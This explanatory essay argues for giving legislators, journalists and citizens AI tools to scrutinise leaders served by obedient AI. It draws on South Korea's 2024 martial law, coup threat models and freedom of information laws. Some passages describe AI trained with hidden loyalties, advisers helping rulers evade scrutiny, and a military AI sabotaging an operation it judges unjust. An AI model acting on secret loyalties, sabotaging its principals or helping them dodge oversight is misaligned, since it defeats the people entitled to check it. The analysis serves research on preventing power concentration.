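# Giving overseers and citizens AI tools to check the people whom obedient AI serves

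## Why AI that obeys perfectly still needs outside scrutiny

Governments and companies increasingly give AI systems work that employees used to do, from drafting letters to picking military targets. Much AI safety research is about making these systems do what the people in charge of them want. Even if that research succeeds, the people in charge may want something harmful. One response is to give AI tools to those with a duty or right to check the people in charge, such as legislators, auditors, board members, journalists and citizens, so that they can find out what those people ask of their AI systems and contest it.

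*Faithful AI* is AI that reliably does what the people entitled to instruct it want, whether or not their aims are good. If a welfare minister asked, a faithful AI assistant would write a simpler application form, and it would just as competently list the claimants who have attended protests against the government. A *principal* is a person or body whose instructions an AI system follows, such as the minister, a head of government or a chief executive. An *overseer* is anyone with a duty or right to check a principal, such as the parliamentary committee that questions the minister or a claimant who asks to see her own file.

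An *epistemic tool* helps people find out what is true. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the AI-powered kind "AI for epistemics" in *AI for AI for Epistemics*. One example would be a program that reads every contract the ministry signed last year and lists those that went to companies owned by the minister's relatives.

Writers on AI sometimes use "obedience" for a different danger. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) is about systems that take a badly specified goal too literally, so that an AI told to maximise profits might decide to get rid of regulatory oversight. Faithful AI would go after the regulator only if the chief executive actually wanted it to, and in that case wording the instruction better would not prevent the harm.

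A survey of 185 officials, which GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, published in October 2026, found that most government workers use AI daily for routine tasks. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, US forces also reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid against Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and to help with targeting in the fighting with Iran.

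### What happens when people refuse

Large abuses of power have needed many willing people. A president who wants to surround a parliament has to send people to do it, and they can refuse, stall or tell somebody.

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which has a constitutional right to demand that martial law end. The Constitutional Court found that he told the army's special warfare commander to break down the doors and "drag out all the people in there" (*The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, The Korea Herald's translation of the judgment).

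Much of the state was then slow to carry out the orders. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) gives the times. Yoon declared martial law at 22:27. The helicopters carrying troops needed clearance from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace, and at 22:46 he refused it because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. He refused three times in all, delaying the helicopters by about 40 minutes. They reached the Assembly at 23:40. By 01:02 enough lawmakers had got inside to pass a resolution demanding an end to martial law.

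Others also objected or refused to help. When the head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command ordered the seizure of the National Election Commission's servers, his legal director and all six of her colleagues objected that it would break the law. The legal director of the Army's 1st Corps advised that its orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops. The deputy head of the intelligence service did not help with arrests when Yoon himself called to ask. Semafor's *South Korea’s military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) reports that one general told local news he had defied an order to drag lawmakers out because it was "clearly an illegal act", and a lawmaker described the forces as "soft-pedaling".

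Other army corps did send troops, and soldiers entered the Election Commission, where they took staff members' phones and filmed the computer systems. The chief of police declined to arrest lawmakers but blockaded parliament, and some members had to climb the wall. Kwak Jong-geun, the special warfare chief, said he had defied the order to drag lawmakers out, but investigators arrested him later that month for sending troops to parliament at all, DW reported. The defence ministry has since dismissed three officers for their part in deploying or transporting troops, according to The Korea Times (2026).

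The case of Colonel Cho Sung-hyun is even less clear. Won credits him with holding his soldiers short of a bridge on the way to the Assembly, and Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry recommended him for a medal alongside Kim Moon-sang. The newspaper later reported that his lawyers had to argue that he thought the operation was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and deliberately kept his instruction passive.

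The refusals were partial, and other things mattered too. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote both to citizens who resisted and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. That seems about right, since Kim's 40 minutes would have made little difference if lawmakers had stayed at home.

Two months earlier, covert drone flights into Pyongyang had gone ahead. Yoon was accused of ordering them to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that an appeal court reduced his sentence over the operation from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026. One plausible reading is that people balk more readily when the wrong is in plain view, with a parliament in front of them, than when they see one piece of a secret operation.

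Suppose an obedient AI answering to the martial law command had been running the airspace desk. Even if it were neither faulty nor malicious, it would have cleared the helicopters at 22:46, because it would have had no reason to wait for an explanation. Forethought argues more generally in its policy paper that as AI replaces officials, officers and soldiers, nobody remains to refuse or delay an unlawful order, and the friction of a large bureaucracy no longer limits how far a leader can impose his will.

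Replacing human staff with obedient AI also removes witnesses. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, who had orders to drag out lawmakers and disperse the crowd, responded passively that night and later testified at the impeachment trial.

*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) cites a case similar to South Korea's, the Soviet coup of 1991. The plotters ordered the Alpha Group special forces to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the opposition were sheltering, but the commanders refused and the coup collapsed.

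One objection to this argument is that the safeguard AI would remove, human refusal, is unreliable, as the drone flights suggest. Officials who stall can also frustrate an elected government's lawful plans. The more serious objection is that AI need not be obedient, since developers could build systems that refuse to help with a coup.

MacAskill and Davidson take this possibility seriously, and their examples show how hard it is to get right. In one, a general plotting a coup tells an AI to set up a new regiment that is loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. If the AI follows the law itself but has no rule against creating AIs that don't, it does as he asks. A differently trained AI sees what he is planning, refuses and reports him. In another, a military AI sabotages an operation that it judges unjust, and the president replaces it with a competitor's pure instruction-follower.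 They also grant that a user determined to grab power can ignore an AI's objections, split the job into innocent-looking tasks, or retrain the model. Built-in refusals may well be worth having, but the principal usually has some say in which AI he gets, much more than he had over the consciences of seven military lawyers.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published with Forethought in 2025, gives the fullest account of where this could lead. A coup is the extreme form of *power concentration*, in which a few people who are hard to remove hold a growing share of control over a state, company or society. The report describes three routes to a coup.

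One risk is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. A president or general who replaces staff with systems that answer to him no longer depends on people who might refuse to cooperate. In the Korean case, such systems would have taken the place of the colonels.

An AI system has a hidden loyalty when someone with access to its development trains it to appear to serve the army or the ministry while actually serving him. Such a system is not faithful by the definition above, since the person it obeys has no right to instruct it. An overseer who reads the official instructions would find nothing wrong with them, because the hidden loyalty comes from the training.

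The remaining route is exclusive access, where a small group, perhaps inside an AI company or a government, controls systems far better than anyone else's at planning, weapons design or cyberattack. Even if these systems are entirely faithful, nobody outside the group has anything comparable with which to understand or resist what the group does. A mild version of unequal access already exists in the United States. Forethought notes that a recent executive order gives parts of the government privileged use of frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

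### Two remedies

One way to make obedient AI safer is to help the people it serves make better requests. An AI adviser could tell a leader that a plan is illegal or reckless, in the hope that he listens. MacAskill and Davidson ask readers to imagine AIs as the closest confidants of Mikhail Gorbachev, who repeatedly refused to use force as the Soviet Union collapsed, or of Churchill after the fall of France.

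The alternative is to equip overseers, in the hope that they can catch and stop conduct that a principal won't give up voluntarily. Their main problem is *information asymmetry*, since they know less than the people they oversee. For example, a committee doesn't know what a minister has asked her AI to do. Several kinds of epistemic tools could help, some already in use and others still mostly designs.

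The simplest tool is record search, which takes in a mass of documents, such as contracts, emails or meeting minutes, and returns a short list of passages for a person to read. Log analysis does the same with *logs*, the stored records of an AI system's outputs and actions and of the *prompts*, or instructions, that users typed into it. Forethought thinks AI systems could be easier to audit than human staff, since they produce written reasoning and records as they work. Other AI systems can scan these for anything suspicious, provided somebody keeps the logs.

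Provenance tracing takes a claim, such as a minister's statement that fraud has doubled, and produces a tree of the citations leading back to the original data. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes how this might work. Software would break documents into individual claims, follow explicit references, infer likely implicit ones, and score each link's reliability, with lower scores for circular citations and conflicts of interest. An overseer might find that four reports confirming the minister's figure all rely on one press release.

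Forethought uses the term "reliability tracking" for rating public figures on their past claims. Software samples what a person has said on the record and sorts the statements into factual claims, predictions and promises. It checks the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against events and the promises against what the person did, then rates the person on each type. Forethought estimated in late 2025 that assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars. The harder problems are social. Vague statements have no clear score, politicians can delete old statements, and people who rate badly have strong reasons to sue or set up a rival rating.

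Automated open-source investigation uses publicly available information to do some of the work of an investigative journalist. It compares a news story or an official action with a database of financial disclosures, organisational ties and past behaviour, then produces about a page on who stands to gain and what may be happening out of sight. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) acknowledges that such analysis is often most valuable where information is most hidden, and that a plausible theory is much easier to generate than a correct one.

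Forecasting tools answer questions asked in ordinary language, such as whether the government will let its emergency powers lapse. They make the question precise enough that the forecast can be scored, look up how often similar things have happened, search for current evidence, and give a probability with an explanation. In February 2026, Forethought rated AI forecasters as comparable to strong human ones. A forecast cannot prove wrongdoing, but it can help a committee with only three researchers decide what they should investigate.

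People in power can use these tools too, not just their overseers. A president could use open-source investigation to find which officers are likely to balk at orders. Forethought calls its designs double-edged and thinks they are most likely to do good if many people have them.

### The accountability chain

Finding out what a principal did is only part of checking them. The full *accountability chain* has five conditions that must all hold: the act is recorded, the record is obtained, the wrongdoing is found, the finding is believed, and someone with power acts on it.

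All five held in Yoon's case. Evidence of his orders, including six calls he made to the police commissioner, reached the Constitutional Court. The court compared his orders with the constitution and found serious violations. The judges ruled unanimously, although four wrote separately, two on each side, about how strictly impeachment trials should treat hearsay. Yoon then faced *sanctions*, the penalties imposed for a proven wrong. The court removed him from office in April 2025, and in February 2026 a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for rebellion, finding that he had sought unchecked power for a "considerable" time, according to AP's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026).

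The chain of five conditions can never be more reliable than its weakest link. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the whole chain holds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the chance that the act is recorded at all falls to 10%, the total drops to about 4%, and a perfect tool for finding wrongs in the records would raise it only to about 5%. A second chain can help, such as a witness who tells a journalist what the official files omit, but obedient AI makes such witnesses scarcer.

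Oversight of government AI already has several gaps. Forethought points out that contracts with AI companies often require zero data retention, so the company keeps no record of what the government asked its model to do. Much military and intelligence work is secret, and legislatures often lack both access to information about it and the capacity to use that information.

The links also affect one another, so a better tool at the third link can damage the first. A principal who expects prosecution may put more effort into *concealment*, which covers any step to keep an act unrecorded, unavailable or hard to recognise. Forethought also expects automated investigation to give people more reason to reveal information selectively.

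The chain is also slow. Removing Yoon took four months and sentencing him took more than fourteen, whereas the Assembly had two hours and thirty-five minutes between his declaration and its vote. Forethought accepts that tools for shared understanding will not help against a sudden takeover with advanced military technology, and expects them to matter more where checks erode gradually.

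## Choosing between advising rulers and equipping those who check them

Advice can work sooner than scrutiny. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon four months after he declared martial law. An AI adviser could have told him hours before the declaration that it would probably fail and that a court would probably find it illegal. If he had believed this, the court would have had no case to decide.

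Advisory tools also need few users. In *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (2026), Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar points out that tools for reflecting on one's own decisions could matter enormously even if only a handful of key decision-makers used them. One Forethought design, a "guardian coach", would warn users in real time about actions they might regret.

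Some disasters are honest mistakes. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden attributes most of the risk of AI systems seizing control from humans to "unforced errors". He argues that almost no powerful person wants that to happen, but many underestimate the danger. His own estimate of the probability would more than halve if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about it. He especially wants AI companies and governments to be well informed when AI that can do nearly all economically relevant work first arrives, so he would show them early what AI advice can do. He would also like forecasting teams inside the companies, because outside projects may fall behind the models that companies keep for themselves.

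Advice works unusually well in Finnveden's example because a president has nothing to gain from an AI takeover, so an accurate picture of the risk gives him a reason to prevent it. But if he wants to cancel an election, good advice may help him do it. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a head of state using AI advice to put AI systems personally loyal to him into the military and to work out which systems would help with a coup. AI could also help him find weak points in constitutional safeguards. Companies face a similar problem, and in one model a chief executive's AI adviser weakens the board.

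Error and self-interest are hard to separate in practice. Finnveden notes that political and self-serving incentives distort what people believe, so a leader may sincerely think that the country will collapse without him. An honest adviser might persuade him otherwise, if he agreed to have one. Finnveden suggests that people are more enthusiastic about a new way of finding the truth while they still expect it to confirm their views. This is a reason to offer rulers AI advice before they know what it will be.

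### Hadshar's argument, tried on two leaders

Hadshar argues for spreading epistemic tools through society in a note she wrote in half an hour to answer sceptics. She deliberately left the opposing case to others. Two kinds of leader are good tests of her argument.

One leader comes from a scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*. A popular president announces that AI systems will replace staff throughout the executive branch, put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Newspapers protest and officials resign, but he goes ahead and pressures the courts into allowing it. The other leader, invented for comparison, has engineers reprogram the army's drones to obey her alone and tells the country after they have finished.

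Hadshar starts from history, in which control of information has mattered both in coups and in backsliding, the gradual weakening of a democracy by its own government. She cites Boese and colleagues, who find that freedom of expression and civil society usually decline first. Her footnote also gives two rival accounts. Levitsky and Ziblatt put the capture of courts and law enforcement first, and Sato and colleagues say the separation of powers weakens before media freedom does. If either account is right, journalists with excellent tools may still be publishing when no independent court remains to act on what they find, as seems to be the case in the popular president's country.

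Past coups suggest there is more hope of stopping the leader with the drones, at least if her force is small. Hadshar cites Singh's argument that coups are coordination games, in which people side with whoever they expect to win. Hadshar told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that a single battalion has sometimes taken a country because the rest of the army assumed it had already won. Tools that showed how few units had joined could correct that assumption, but they won't help if the drones can defeat everyone else.

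Hadshar also expects AI to make public understanding matter more than it used to, partly because good understanding builds on itself. People who already reason well find it easier to recognise and adopt a good tool. Bad information builds on itself too, which could favour a president with a friendly press. There may be no time for either process against the drones, and Hadshar accepts in the interview that these feedback loops are probably too slow to matter much when change is very fast.

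Hadshar mainly argues that if everyone correctly understood their own interests, several ways of gaining unchecked power would no longer work. A leader would struggle to win a referendum or a parliamentary majority for something that voters could see would hurt them. She makes an exception for cases where concentrated power does serve the majority, which may include that of the popular president. In the interview she imagines an automated economy in which nobody has a job and whoever offers the best state handouts wins the election. People go along with this because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Those voters may understand their finances perfectly well, but Hadshar worries that they may be giving up a political voice that their children will want back. Many voters also tolerate undemocratic acts by politicians they like.

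Hadshar names the fait accompli as another exception, along with collusion between a government and powerful private companies. She replies that somebody then has to explain why people failed to see the fait accompli coming and organise against it. This is fair where preparations leave traces, such as a contract for new command software, but the tools must then be in use months before the announcement.

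Courts and legislatures, she argues, respond to public opinion. If voters could see that a better-funded Congress served them, Congress would be more likely to increase its own funding, and judges would be more likely to resist an executive action that everyone recognised as a power grab. But if the president is popular, judges who follow public opinion will side with him. In the drone case, the judges may rule correctly and still have nobody able to enforce the ruling.

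Her practical points are stronger. People can build these tools without waiting for a law. Many other safeguards depend on the policies of governments or AI companies, which could fail if the political climate turns against them. Journalists who already use a search program don't need the president's approval to keep using it, although he may still be able to cut off access to the records it searches.

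### When there is nothing to hide

Part of the hope for these tools depends on people needing secrecy to take power. Forethought expects the tools to make risky actions harder to hide, which would matter a great deal against AI with hidden loyalties. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a hypothetical chief executive whose AI workforce builds each new generation of models to be loyal to him without any other human knowing, a plan that fails if somebody finds out in time.

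The popular president's opponents already know what he has done but disagree about what it means. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that even members of the elite may struggle to tell ordinary corruption and collusion from a change that will permanently take away their power. A forecasting tool might help by showing what usually followed when other leaders took similar steps.

Shared analysis can also matter when the facts are public. Forethought expects the story to become much harder to manipulate if many people have access to similar analyses. Each opponent would also know that others had seen the same thing, which makes it safer to speak up, but if the president really is popular, opponents would learn that too.

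Some people used to defend secrecy in AI development as a safety measure. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* reports that its author once believed openness would start a race to build human-level AI, which the least careful developer would win. He has changed his mind because he thinks the race is, to a significant extent, happening anyway.

### Slow feedback and clerical work

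A more technical objection is that AI helps least with the questions that matter most here. Models have improved fastest in mathematics and coding, where a program can mark an answer within seconds, but it takes years to find out whether a court reform will end in one-party rule. Finnveden expects forecasts more than a year ahead to have no record of outcomes to train on, so developers will have to rely on human feedback. Scenario planning has the same difficulty, because nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then. In the version Forethought sketches, AI systems play the main actors in a crisis hundreds of times while a "game master" system judges what their moves achieve. Any bias in the game master would distort every result.

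This seems to harm advice at least as much as scrutiny, since a ruler mostly wants to know about long-run consequences. A model trained on human approval may also learn to flatter him.

Scrutiny partly avoids this problem because much of it is clerical. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter argues that most of the work of establishing what is true is checking, such as tracing provenance and collecting the best arguments on each side. On this view, AI helps mainly by supplying far more of that labour, and deep insight matters less. For example, an auditor needs somebody to read ten thousand pages to discover that four winning bidders share an address. She also gets quick feedback, because she can check the finding by opening the four files.

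That answers the objection for contracts, expenses and contradictions between a minister's statements and her files. It is a much weaker answer for questions of motive, such as whether an emergency decree was a sincere mistake or a first step towards permanent rule. The same reader thinks the larger task may be getting people to care about accuracy when it conflicts with loyalty to their own side, and an auditor's program can't make a partisan committee care.

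### Everyone, or a few key overseers

Forethought distinguishes raising the floor, so that everybody understands more, from raising the ceiling, so that the clearest thinkers understand even more. Some tools, such as community notes on the social network X, work only if they are widely adopted. A correction appears under a post only if a large share of readers across the political spectrum find it helpful, so the system depends on many people rating notes and trusting the result.

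Other tools can be very useful even if few people use them. An investigative journalist who uses automated open-source investigation tools doesn't need her readers to run them too. Hadshar thinks provenance tracing could also be valuable even if only academics, lawyers and economists used it, because people in power already listen to them.

Equipping a few overseers is also more affordable than equipping every citizen. Forethought estimated the cost of flagging misleading rhetoric in everything a person reads. At 30 pages an hour and 20 sentences a page, with five AI queries per sentence and 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per query, an hour's reading uses three million tokens. At 2025 prices, that would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars. Few citizens would pay this for their morning news, but a legislature could easily afford it for an important bill,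 and one annotated copy would serve every member.

Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that some narrower groups are probably more important checks than the public as a whole, and that she would especially like legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have excellent AI. Finnveden thinks it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful epistemic tools at around the same time, so that they can check one another. Opposition parties are a good choice because they want to find the government's mistakes. Forethought notes that an organisation adopts such a tool only when someone in it will stake their reputation on it, and a committee chair from the governing party may not want to.

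But narrow adoption supports a weaker conclusion than Hadshar's central claim. Defeating a referendum takes millions of voters who understand what it would do to them, and judges who respond to public opinion need an informed public. A few well-equipped overseers can uncover a wrong, but they still have to convince people who lack their tools. Finnveden suggests that institutions with different political affiliations verify the same AI methods, or train their own truth-seeking systems and see whether the answers converge. Citizens could then rely on whichever institution they already trust.

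### A calculation

Which of the two remedies prevents more harm depends largely on how much harm comes from error and how much from self-interest. Suppose, for illustration, that good advice prevents half of the harm that principals do by mistake and none of the harm they do for their own benefit, while scrutiny prevents a quarter of each. Advice would then prevent more harm than scrutiny only if mistakes caused more harm than self-interest did.

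If error causes a share *e* of all harm, advice prevents 0.5*e* of the total and scrutiny prevents 0.25, so advice prevents more only when *e* is above one half. More generally, let *H* be the fraction of error harm that advice prevents minus the fraction that scrutiny prevents, and let *G* be the fraction of self-interested harm that scrutiny prevents minus the fraction that advice prevents. When both are positive, advice prevents more harm overall if *e* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *H*).

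| Assumption | Advice wins if error causes more than |
|---|---|
| As above | 50% of harm |
| Advice also makes self-interested harm a tenth worse | 58% |
| Advice also prevents a tenth of self-interested harm | 38% |
| Scrutiny prevents only a tenth of self-interested harm, as it might with a popular leader | 29% |
| The ruler ignores half the advice, so it prevents only a quarter of error harm | Never |

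The ruler's willingness to listen has the largest effect. If he ignores half of what he hears, advice can at best tie with scrutiny, and only when every harm is an honest mistake. The assumption about scrutiny may also be too optimistic. If scrutiny works only when every link in the accountability chain holds, and that happens one time in three, it has to prevent about three-quarters of the harm each time it works to meet that assumption. Deterrence would make this easier, since a minister who expects exposure may never sign the contract.

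The calculation uses shares of harm, which can differ a lot from shares of decisions. Suppose nine in ten bad decisions are mistakes, and the tenth is a power grab that does twenty times as much damage as each mistake. Error then causes only 9/29 of the harm, or about 31%, and scrutiny is the better choice on the original assumptions. In Finnveden's case of AI takeover, by contrast, the catastrophe comes mostly from error. So the same person could reasonably favour advice for preventing AI takeover and scrutiny for preventing coups.

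### Using both

The two remedies can be used together. If error causes half of the harm and the remedies work independently, together they prevent about 44% of the harm, compared with 25% for either alone. They might prevent more, because a president who expects a committee to examine his decision has more reason to listen when his adviser calls it illegal.

But an adviser can also help him evade the committee. Suppose it helps him escape all scrutiny of his self-interested acts and makes those acts a tenth more harmful. If error causes half of the harm, the two remedies together prevent about 26% of the total, barely more than scrutiny alone. If error causes a fifth, they prevent less than 5%, and the country would have done much better to equip only the overseers.

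Unequal resources make this worse. Forethought worries that if these tools keep improving as users spend more on computing power, the richest actors will use their better foresight to outmanoeuvre everyone else. A government might also use its AI to confuse the public, and its early access to frontier models gives its adviser a head start over any tool a legislature can use.

Scrutiny can also interfere with advice. A minister who expects journalists to read her exchanges with an AI adviser may stop asking it frank questions, including whether her plan is legal.

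Overseers can also be people whom obedient AI serves. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that government oversight of AI companies may make a company coup less likely but make it easier for officials to abuse their position. Checking models for secret loyalties could similarly weaken companies' ability to check the state, since a well-meaning company might have planned to switch its systems off if a government used them to seize power. Giving AI tools to a regulator that answers to the president may therefore mostly strengthen the president, unless the legislature and the courts get comparable tools at about the same time.

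## Using freedom of information laws

Journalists need to obtain government contracts before they can use a tool to search them. A *freedom of information law* gives the public a right to obtain records that the government holds, subject to exemptions. About 119 countries have one, according to a count cited in *Electoral Incentives and Government Transparency* (Fisman, Malatinszky and Yegen, 2025). The main weakness of these laws is that the officials who must release the records often work for the people the records might embarrass.

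### How a request works

The US Freedom of Information Act illustrates the usual steps for requesting records. Suppose a reporter wants to know which executives a senior official met in March.

Any person may request records under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) without giving a reason. The request only has to describe the records reasonably and follow the agency's published procedure. The Act covers the executive branch, including the military, but not Congress, the courts or private companies. An agency can reject a request by calling it improper or too vague. Agencies closed about 9% of requests on those grounds in the fiscal year ending September 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), though many of those requests may really have been defective.

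The agency then searches for records, which can be in any format, either manually or with automated tools. Washington DC's open government office explains on its website, Open DC, that under city law a text message about official business is a public record even on an employee's personal phone. The office warns records officers not to assume that searching official email is enough. Federal agencies answered nearly 30% of requests in 2025 by saying that no records existed, and a requester can rarely tell whether a better search would have found some. Courts are only beginning to hear disputes over whether officials' AI prompts count as records.

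The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply. It can pause that period once to ask the reporter for information and again to settle questions about fees, and it can take another ten working days if the request is unusually large or involves other offices. If it needs still more time, it can offer her a choice between narrowing her request and accepting a later date. When the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, asked the Office of Management and Budget for a political appointee's calendar, the office told the group to expect to wait three to five years, according to the news outlet NOTUS.

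Nine exemptions protect, among other things, classified information, trade secrets, privileged internal memos, personal privacy and law enforcement. An agency may generally use one only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would do harm, and it must release whatever it can separate from the exempt parts. Of the requests that agencies decided on their merits in 2025, they granted 19% in full, refused 6% entirely, and granted 75% in part, which can mean blacking out a single phone number or many pages.

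Officials can also stretch an exemption. NOTUS, citing Wired, reports that Customs and Border Protection fired at least three people from its records office, including the director, after one of them objected to labelling finished assessments as drafts. Draft status would have let the government withhold the assessments.

If the agency refuses, the reporter can appeal to its head, who is often the person least likely to want the records released. The head has 20 working days to answer, but appeals took 94 days on average in 2025.

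She can then go to court, or go there directly if the agency missed its original deadline. Her position is much stronger there, because the judge considers the matter afresh, can read the documents in private, and requires the agency to justify withholding them. If she wins, the government may have to pay her legal costs. But she needs a lawyer first, and the agency may only want to delay. In January 2015, a month before Chicago's mayoral election, journalists asked the city's police for dashcam footage of an officer shooting 17-year-old Laquan McDonald. The police refused, and released it only after a long court case, in November, months after the election. Internal emails later revealed that the mayor's office and city lawyers had worked together to withhold it until the election was over.

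### What the laws have achieved

Peisakhin and Pinto (2010), in *Is transparency an effective anti‐corruption strategy?*, ran a field experiment on ration cards, which entitle poor households in Delhi to free or subsidised food. They recruited about 100 slum dwellers who qualified for a card and divided them into four groups. One group only applied. Another added a letter of support from a local charity. A third paid a middleman a $20 bribe. The last group applied and then filed a request under India's Right to Information Act, asking about the application's status and the average waiting time. That request cost 25 cents, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Shine a light*.

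*Using RTI Rivals Bribery in Fighting Bureaucracy* (2011) reports that 94% of those who paid a bribe or filed a request had a card within a year, compared with 21% of everyone else. The median wait was 82 days with a bribe, 120 with a request and 343 with neither. The charity's letter made almost no difference. In a companion study on voter registration, poor applicants waited 140 days with a bribe and 164 with a request. Middle-class applicants who filed requests waited only two weeks less than poor applicants who did the same.

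With about 25 people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too big to be chance. It's less clear whether the result would hold in other cases. Peisakhin and Pinto couldn't say exactly why the requests worked, and the clerks had little to lose besides the bribe by processing a valid application, while a minister who has given contracts to her relatives has much more to lose.

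Most evidence on corruption itself comes from comparing places before and after they change their laws. In *Sunshine as disinfectant*, Cordis and Warren (2014) studied US states that replaced a weak law with a strong one. Corruption convictions of state and local officials roughly doubled after the switch, then declined over the years. Cordis and Warren think the strong laws first improved detection and then deterred officials, who committed about 20% fewer corrupt acts.

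Convictions can rise while corruption falls because the number of convictions depends on both how many corrupt acts officials commit and how often prosecutors catch them. Suppose officials commit 100 corrupt acts a year and five lead to convictions. A stronger law doubles the chance of conviction, so the next year brings ten. Fearing conviction, officials then commit only 80 acts the following year, and eight lead to convictions. Corruption has fallen by a fifth, but convictions are 60% higher than before the law. They would return to five only if officials committed half as many corrupt acts as they did before the law.

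Cordis and Warren checked their result against federal officials, to whom the state laws do not apply. Convictions of federal officials showed no similar change, so a general crackdown by prosecutors probably doesn't explain the result. The 20% figure is less certain, because convictions could decline in much the same way if officials stayed as corrupt but became better at hiding it.

Comparisons between countries are less encouraging. Costa's *Do Freedom of Information Laws Decrease Corruption?* (2013) found that perceived corruption rose after countries adopted these laws, mainly in the first years and in countries with a free press. This is consistent with the laws exposing more corruption, since a free press would publish what the requests uncovered. If the laws also deterred corruption, perceived corruption should eventually fall, but Costa found no significant long-term fall. CIPE's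 *Are Freedom of Information Laws Working?* describes another large study that did find one.

Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is Sunlight Really a Good Disinfectant?* (2016) adds that governments often pass transparency laws after a scandal or when corruption is getting worse, so perceptions may deteriorate afterwards for unrelated reasons. The blog's author supports such laws but was less sure of them after the research.

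In *Disruptive or beneficial?*, Worthy and Hazell draw on three studies of how Britain's Freedom of Information Act, in force since 2005, affected central government, local government and parliament. They conclude that it made government more transparent and accountable. Requests helped expose MPs' expenses claims in 2009, which led to resignations, and in 2012 they brought down an entire parish council in Suffolk. But the Act did not increase public participation, understanding of how government makes decisions, or trust. Trust may even have fallen because of the expenses scandal, though that is not a good reason to have kept the claims secret.

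Worthy and Hazell also looked for a "chilling effect", in which officials stop writing things down for fear of disclosure, and found none. In *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, Worthy (2025) still sees none among ordinary civil servants, who expect more trouble for lacking a record than for having one. He worries more about senior politicians, some of whom have discussed deleting messages because a request might cover them.

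### Strong laws, weak compliance

A country can have an excellent freedom of information law and still release very little. Fisman and colleagues measured what agencies do in practice, using 99,396 requests that people filed through the website MuckRock between 2010 and 2024. Many users send the same request to agencies in several states on the same day, so the researchers could compare, for example, a police department whose mayor was about to face an election with one whose mayor wasn't.

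On average, an approaching election made no difference. But in the most corrupt quarter of states, the chance that an agency would refuse a request or delay it until after the vote rose by about 11 percentage points, from a base of 37%. Agencies in corrupt states also refused more requests in general, but refusals were almost unrelated to how strong a state's law was on paper.

The measure of corruption here is federal convictions, which, as in Cordis and Warren's study, partly reflect how much corruption is detected. That probably doesn't undermine the finding, because states that refuse more requests should, if anything, uncover less corruption and appear less corrupt than they are.

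One answer is to have someone other than the officials with something to hide handle the requests. In a later article, Fisman, Malatinszky and Yegen (2026) favour this in principle but say it is hard to arrange. For example, a records officer at the Chicago police might not report to the mayor, but the officer's colleagues all report to a superintendent whom the mayor appointed.

### How governments weaken the laws

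Mexico had done more than most countries to solve this problem. Its transparency institute, INAI, was independent of the president and could order agencies to release records. Congress amended the constitution in late 2024 to abolish the institute, and a March 2025 law moved its main work to a ministry under the president. The government presented the change as a way to save money. Mexicans can still file requests, but the executive now has much more say over appeals against its own refusals.

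India kept its information commissioners, who hear appeals under the law that the Delhi applicants used, but in 2019 parliament let the central government set their pay and terms of office. A 2023 data protection act widened the exemption for personal information. Previously, officials could withhold such information only if it had no connection with public activity or would invade someone's privacy without justification. Since November 2025, the exemption has covered personal information in general. The government points out that a separate clause still allows disclosure in the public interest. Even so, an official who doesn't want to say who received a subsidy can now refuse the initial request more easily.

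In California, the League of California Cities and the state association of counties helped write Assembly Bill 1821. The June 2026 version would have let agencies charge $22 to $66 an hour to find and review records requested for "commercial use", and take people to court over requests the agencies considered malicious (Cushing, 2026, *Public Records Bill Would Make California The 'Most Secretive' State*). Its sponsor, Blanca Pacheco, said agencies needed protection from being "inundated", especially by AI-generated requests.

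Wolffe's *Fierce opposition tanks plan to restrict access to California government records* (2026) reports that she scaled the bill back after fierce opposition. The final version dropped the extra fees and the lawsuits, according to Brechner News' *California extends time to respond to requests*. It became law on 30 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1821* (2026), and gives agencies ten business days to respond instead of ten calendar days, plus up to 14 more in unusual circumstances. The total can reach nearly five weeks, which is annoying for a reporter but much better than the original bill.

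A government can also weaken a freedom of information law without changing it, by cutting the staff who carry it out. The US Department of Education lost 54% of its full-time records staff between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and its backlog grew by 84%, according to OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Backlogs don't always grow when staff are cut, though. The Treasury lost 39% of its staff, and its backlog barely changed. An agency can also shrink its backlog by closing old requests. NOTUS reports that the Energy Department announced it would close every pending request from before October 2024 unless the requester emailed to object.

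### AI and the backlog

US agencies have fallen behind on freedom of information requests, according to Department of Justice figures. A request counts as backlogged once it has passed the legal deadline.

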